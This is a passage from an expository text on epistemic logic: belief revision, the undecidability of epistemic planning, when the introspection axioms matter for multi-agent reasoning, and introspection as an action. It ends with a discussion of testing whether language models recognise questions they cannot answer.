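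KD45 also fails at the third stage, because it requires consistent beliefs. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* calls this a well-known problem and counts a plan as valid only if every situation the plan passes through satisfies the axioms. *Classification of $\sigma$-validity in iterated announcements* (2026) finds the same kind of failure when agents hear a series of true and false announcements.

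The visitor needs a way to give up her belief in tails. Thielscher and Son start from the standard postulates for revising one agent's beliefs, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Under these postulates, an agent accepts new information, simply adds it to her beliefs if it conflicts with none of them, and ends up with consistent beliefs unless the information is inconsistent. Thielscher and Son adapt the postulates to models that also contain agents' beliefs about one another. They prove that one simple method of revision satisfies all of the adapted postulates, and all but one of a further set for repeated revisions. They consider the problem increasingly important for AI agents that work together and may disagree about whether the conditions for a plan's next step are met.

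To allow for error, epistemologists reject axiom 5 and keep factivity, because they study knowledge. Planners who switch to KD45 instead give up factivity and keep axiom 5, because they no longer need an operator for knowledge. A planner with operators for both knowledge and belief would have to avoid the premises that imply all belief is knowledge.

Neither choice makes planning easy. Even with S5, no program can determine for every problem whether a plan exists. The problem was already known to be undecidable for actions that change only what agents know, if an action's conditions can contain two layers of knowledge ("Ann knows that Bob knows"). *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) proves the same for such actions with at most one layer. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* makes the problem decidable by adding an axiom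 to S5: if Ann knows that Bob knows p, then Bob knows that Ann knows p. This suits teams whose members act in full view of one another. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) instead uses a neural network to guide the search for a plan, in a planner whose basic operator is belief.

### When introspection matters for reasoning about others

Much of this reasoning is about other agents, and it may not need introspection. In the muddy children puzzle, three children can see one another's foreheads but not their own. Children 1 and 2 have muddy foreheads, and child 3 does not. A parent announces that at least one child is muddy and asks anyone who knows that she is muddy to step forward. Nobody does, but when the parent asks again, children 1 and 2 step forward.

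Ding, Holliday and Zhang (2019), in *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?*, derive child 1's conclusion from four things that she knows:

- Child 2 knows that if neither child 1 nor child 3 is muddy, child 2 is.
- Child 2 knows that child 3 is not muddy.
- If child 1 is not muddy, child 2 knows that she is not.
- Child 2 did not know that she herself was muddy, since she did not step forward.

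Child 1 can then reason as follows:

1. If child 2 had known that child 1 was clean, she would have known that both of the others were clean.
2. She would then have known that she herself was muddy.
3. She did not know this, so she did not know that child 1 was clean.
4. If child 1 were clean, child 2 would have known it. So child 1 is muddy.

The derivation uses closure under known implication, but it does not use either introspection axiom or even factivity. The knowledge operators also alternate between agents, so child 1 reasons about what child 2 knows but never about what child 1 knows that it knows.

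Ding and colleagues prove a general result about formulas in which no agent's operator applies directly to another operator of the same agent. "Ann believes that Bill believes that Ann believes p" qualifies, but "Ann believes that Ann believes p" does not. For belief, adding axioms 4 and 5 does not make any new formula of this kind provable, whether or not the logic requires beliefs to be consistent. Neither does adding the symmetry axiom. A designer who needs only such formulas therefore does not have to resolve the dispute about introspection for belief.

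The two axioms can still save work. In a logic that has both, every formula is equivalent to one in which the operators alternate, so a program can rewrite a formula into that form and then test it with simpler methods that assume no introspection.

The result does not extend to knowledge. The following formula alternates between agents a and b, and S5 proves it, but S4 does not:

> ¬Kₐ¬K_bKₐp → p

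It means that if, for all a knows, b knows that a knows p, then p is true. The proof in S5 is short:

1. If b knows that a knows p, then a knows p (factivity).
2. So if, for all a knows, b knows that a knows p, then for all a knows, a knows p.
3. By the symmetry axiom, p is true.

Factivity lets us drop b's operator from between a's two operators, so the formula is about a's knowledge of her own knowledge. Dana's case refutes the formula. Suppose a neighbour watches the street and always knows whether the car is there and what Dana knows about it. In the bad world, for all Dana knows, the neighbour knows that Dana knows where her car is. But the car is gone, so Dana does not know where it is.

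If a formula has no agent's operator anywhere inside the scope of another operator of the same agent, S5 proves it only if it already follows from closure and factivity. Ding and colleagues point out that such formulas can express very little. With two agents, for example, they can nest knowledge only two layers deep. Common belief also makes introspection relevant again, because if p is common belief, Ann believes that she believes p.

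### Introspection as an act

Agents that lack introspection might be able to acquire it. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada (2019), in *Introspection as an Action in Relational Models*, model introspection as an action that changes the agent's accessibility relation. Their act of negative introspection adds the fewest arrows needed to make the relation Euclidean. If an agent does not know a plain fact p before the act, she still does not know it afterwards, but she now knows that she does not.

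In Dana's model, the act adds one arrow, from the good world to the bad one. The result is the sceptic's model, in which she does not know where her car is even in the good world. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada acknowledge that the act can erase knowledge of facts in this way.

Bob, whose model has the same structure, could gain introspection without losing any knowledge by noticing that he had not been told which state he was in. This removes an arrow instead of adding one. Which change is realistic for a machine depends on its local state. If its memory differs between the two worlds, a program can tell them apart by checking that memory. Otherwise, the machine can satisfy axiom 5 only by treating both worlds as possible in each of them.

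The act does not work for every statement about knowledge. In the bad world, Dana does not know that she is ignorant of where her car is. The act gives her this knowledge, so she cannot learn from the act that she lacks it.

Adding arrows works even less well for positive introspection. For Magoo, who can judge a tree's height only to within an inch, it would make every height accessible from every other, so he would know nothing about how tall the tree was. Fervari and Velázquez-Quesada therefore define another act, which removes the arrows from worlds where a given proposition is true to worlds where it is false. If Magoo performs it for "the tree is not 102 inches tall" when the tree is 100 inches tall, he still knows this and also knows that he knows it. But he could then rule out 102 inches even if the tree were 101 inches tall, which his eyesight does not allow.

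### Language models and questions they cannot answer

One simple test of whether a language model recognises its own ignorance mixes answerable and unanswerable questions and counts how often the model declines to answer each kind. Halpern writes that a knowledge base should ideally answer "Yes" if it knows that a statement is true, "No" if it knows that it is false, and "I don't know" otherwise. He notes that one cannot tell from individual runs whether a system meets this specification, because what it knows depends on the whole set of runs. The question test records answers from only some of those runs.

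If knowledge is defined as the information in a system's state, axiom 5 is true of a language model regardless of what it answers. When a model invents an answer to an unanswerable question, its state carries no information about the answer. By this definition, the model knows that it does not know the answer. The invented answer is evidence about what the model can compute and report, which is closer to algorithmic knowledge.

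A perfect score would not establish axiom 5 for knowledge in the everyday sense either. An unanswerable question may be recognizable from its wording, for example if it obviously leaves out a necessary detail. Dana's error is harder to detect, because the question about her car's location has an answer and she is confident of the wrong one. To look for errors like hers, a tester would have to decide which of a model's answers count as knowledge, then check whether the model can tell these from the rest. Any confident mistake would be a counterexample to the axiom, although a user may only need such mistakes to be rare.
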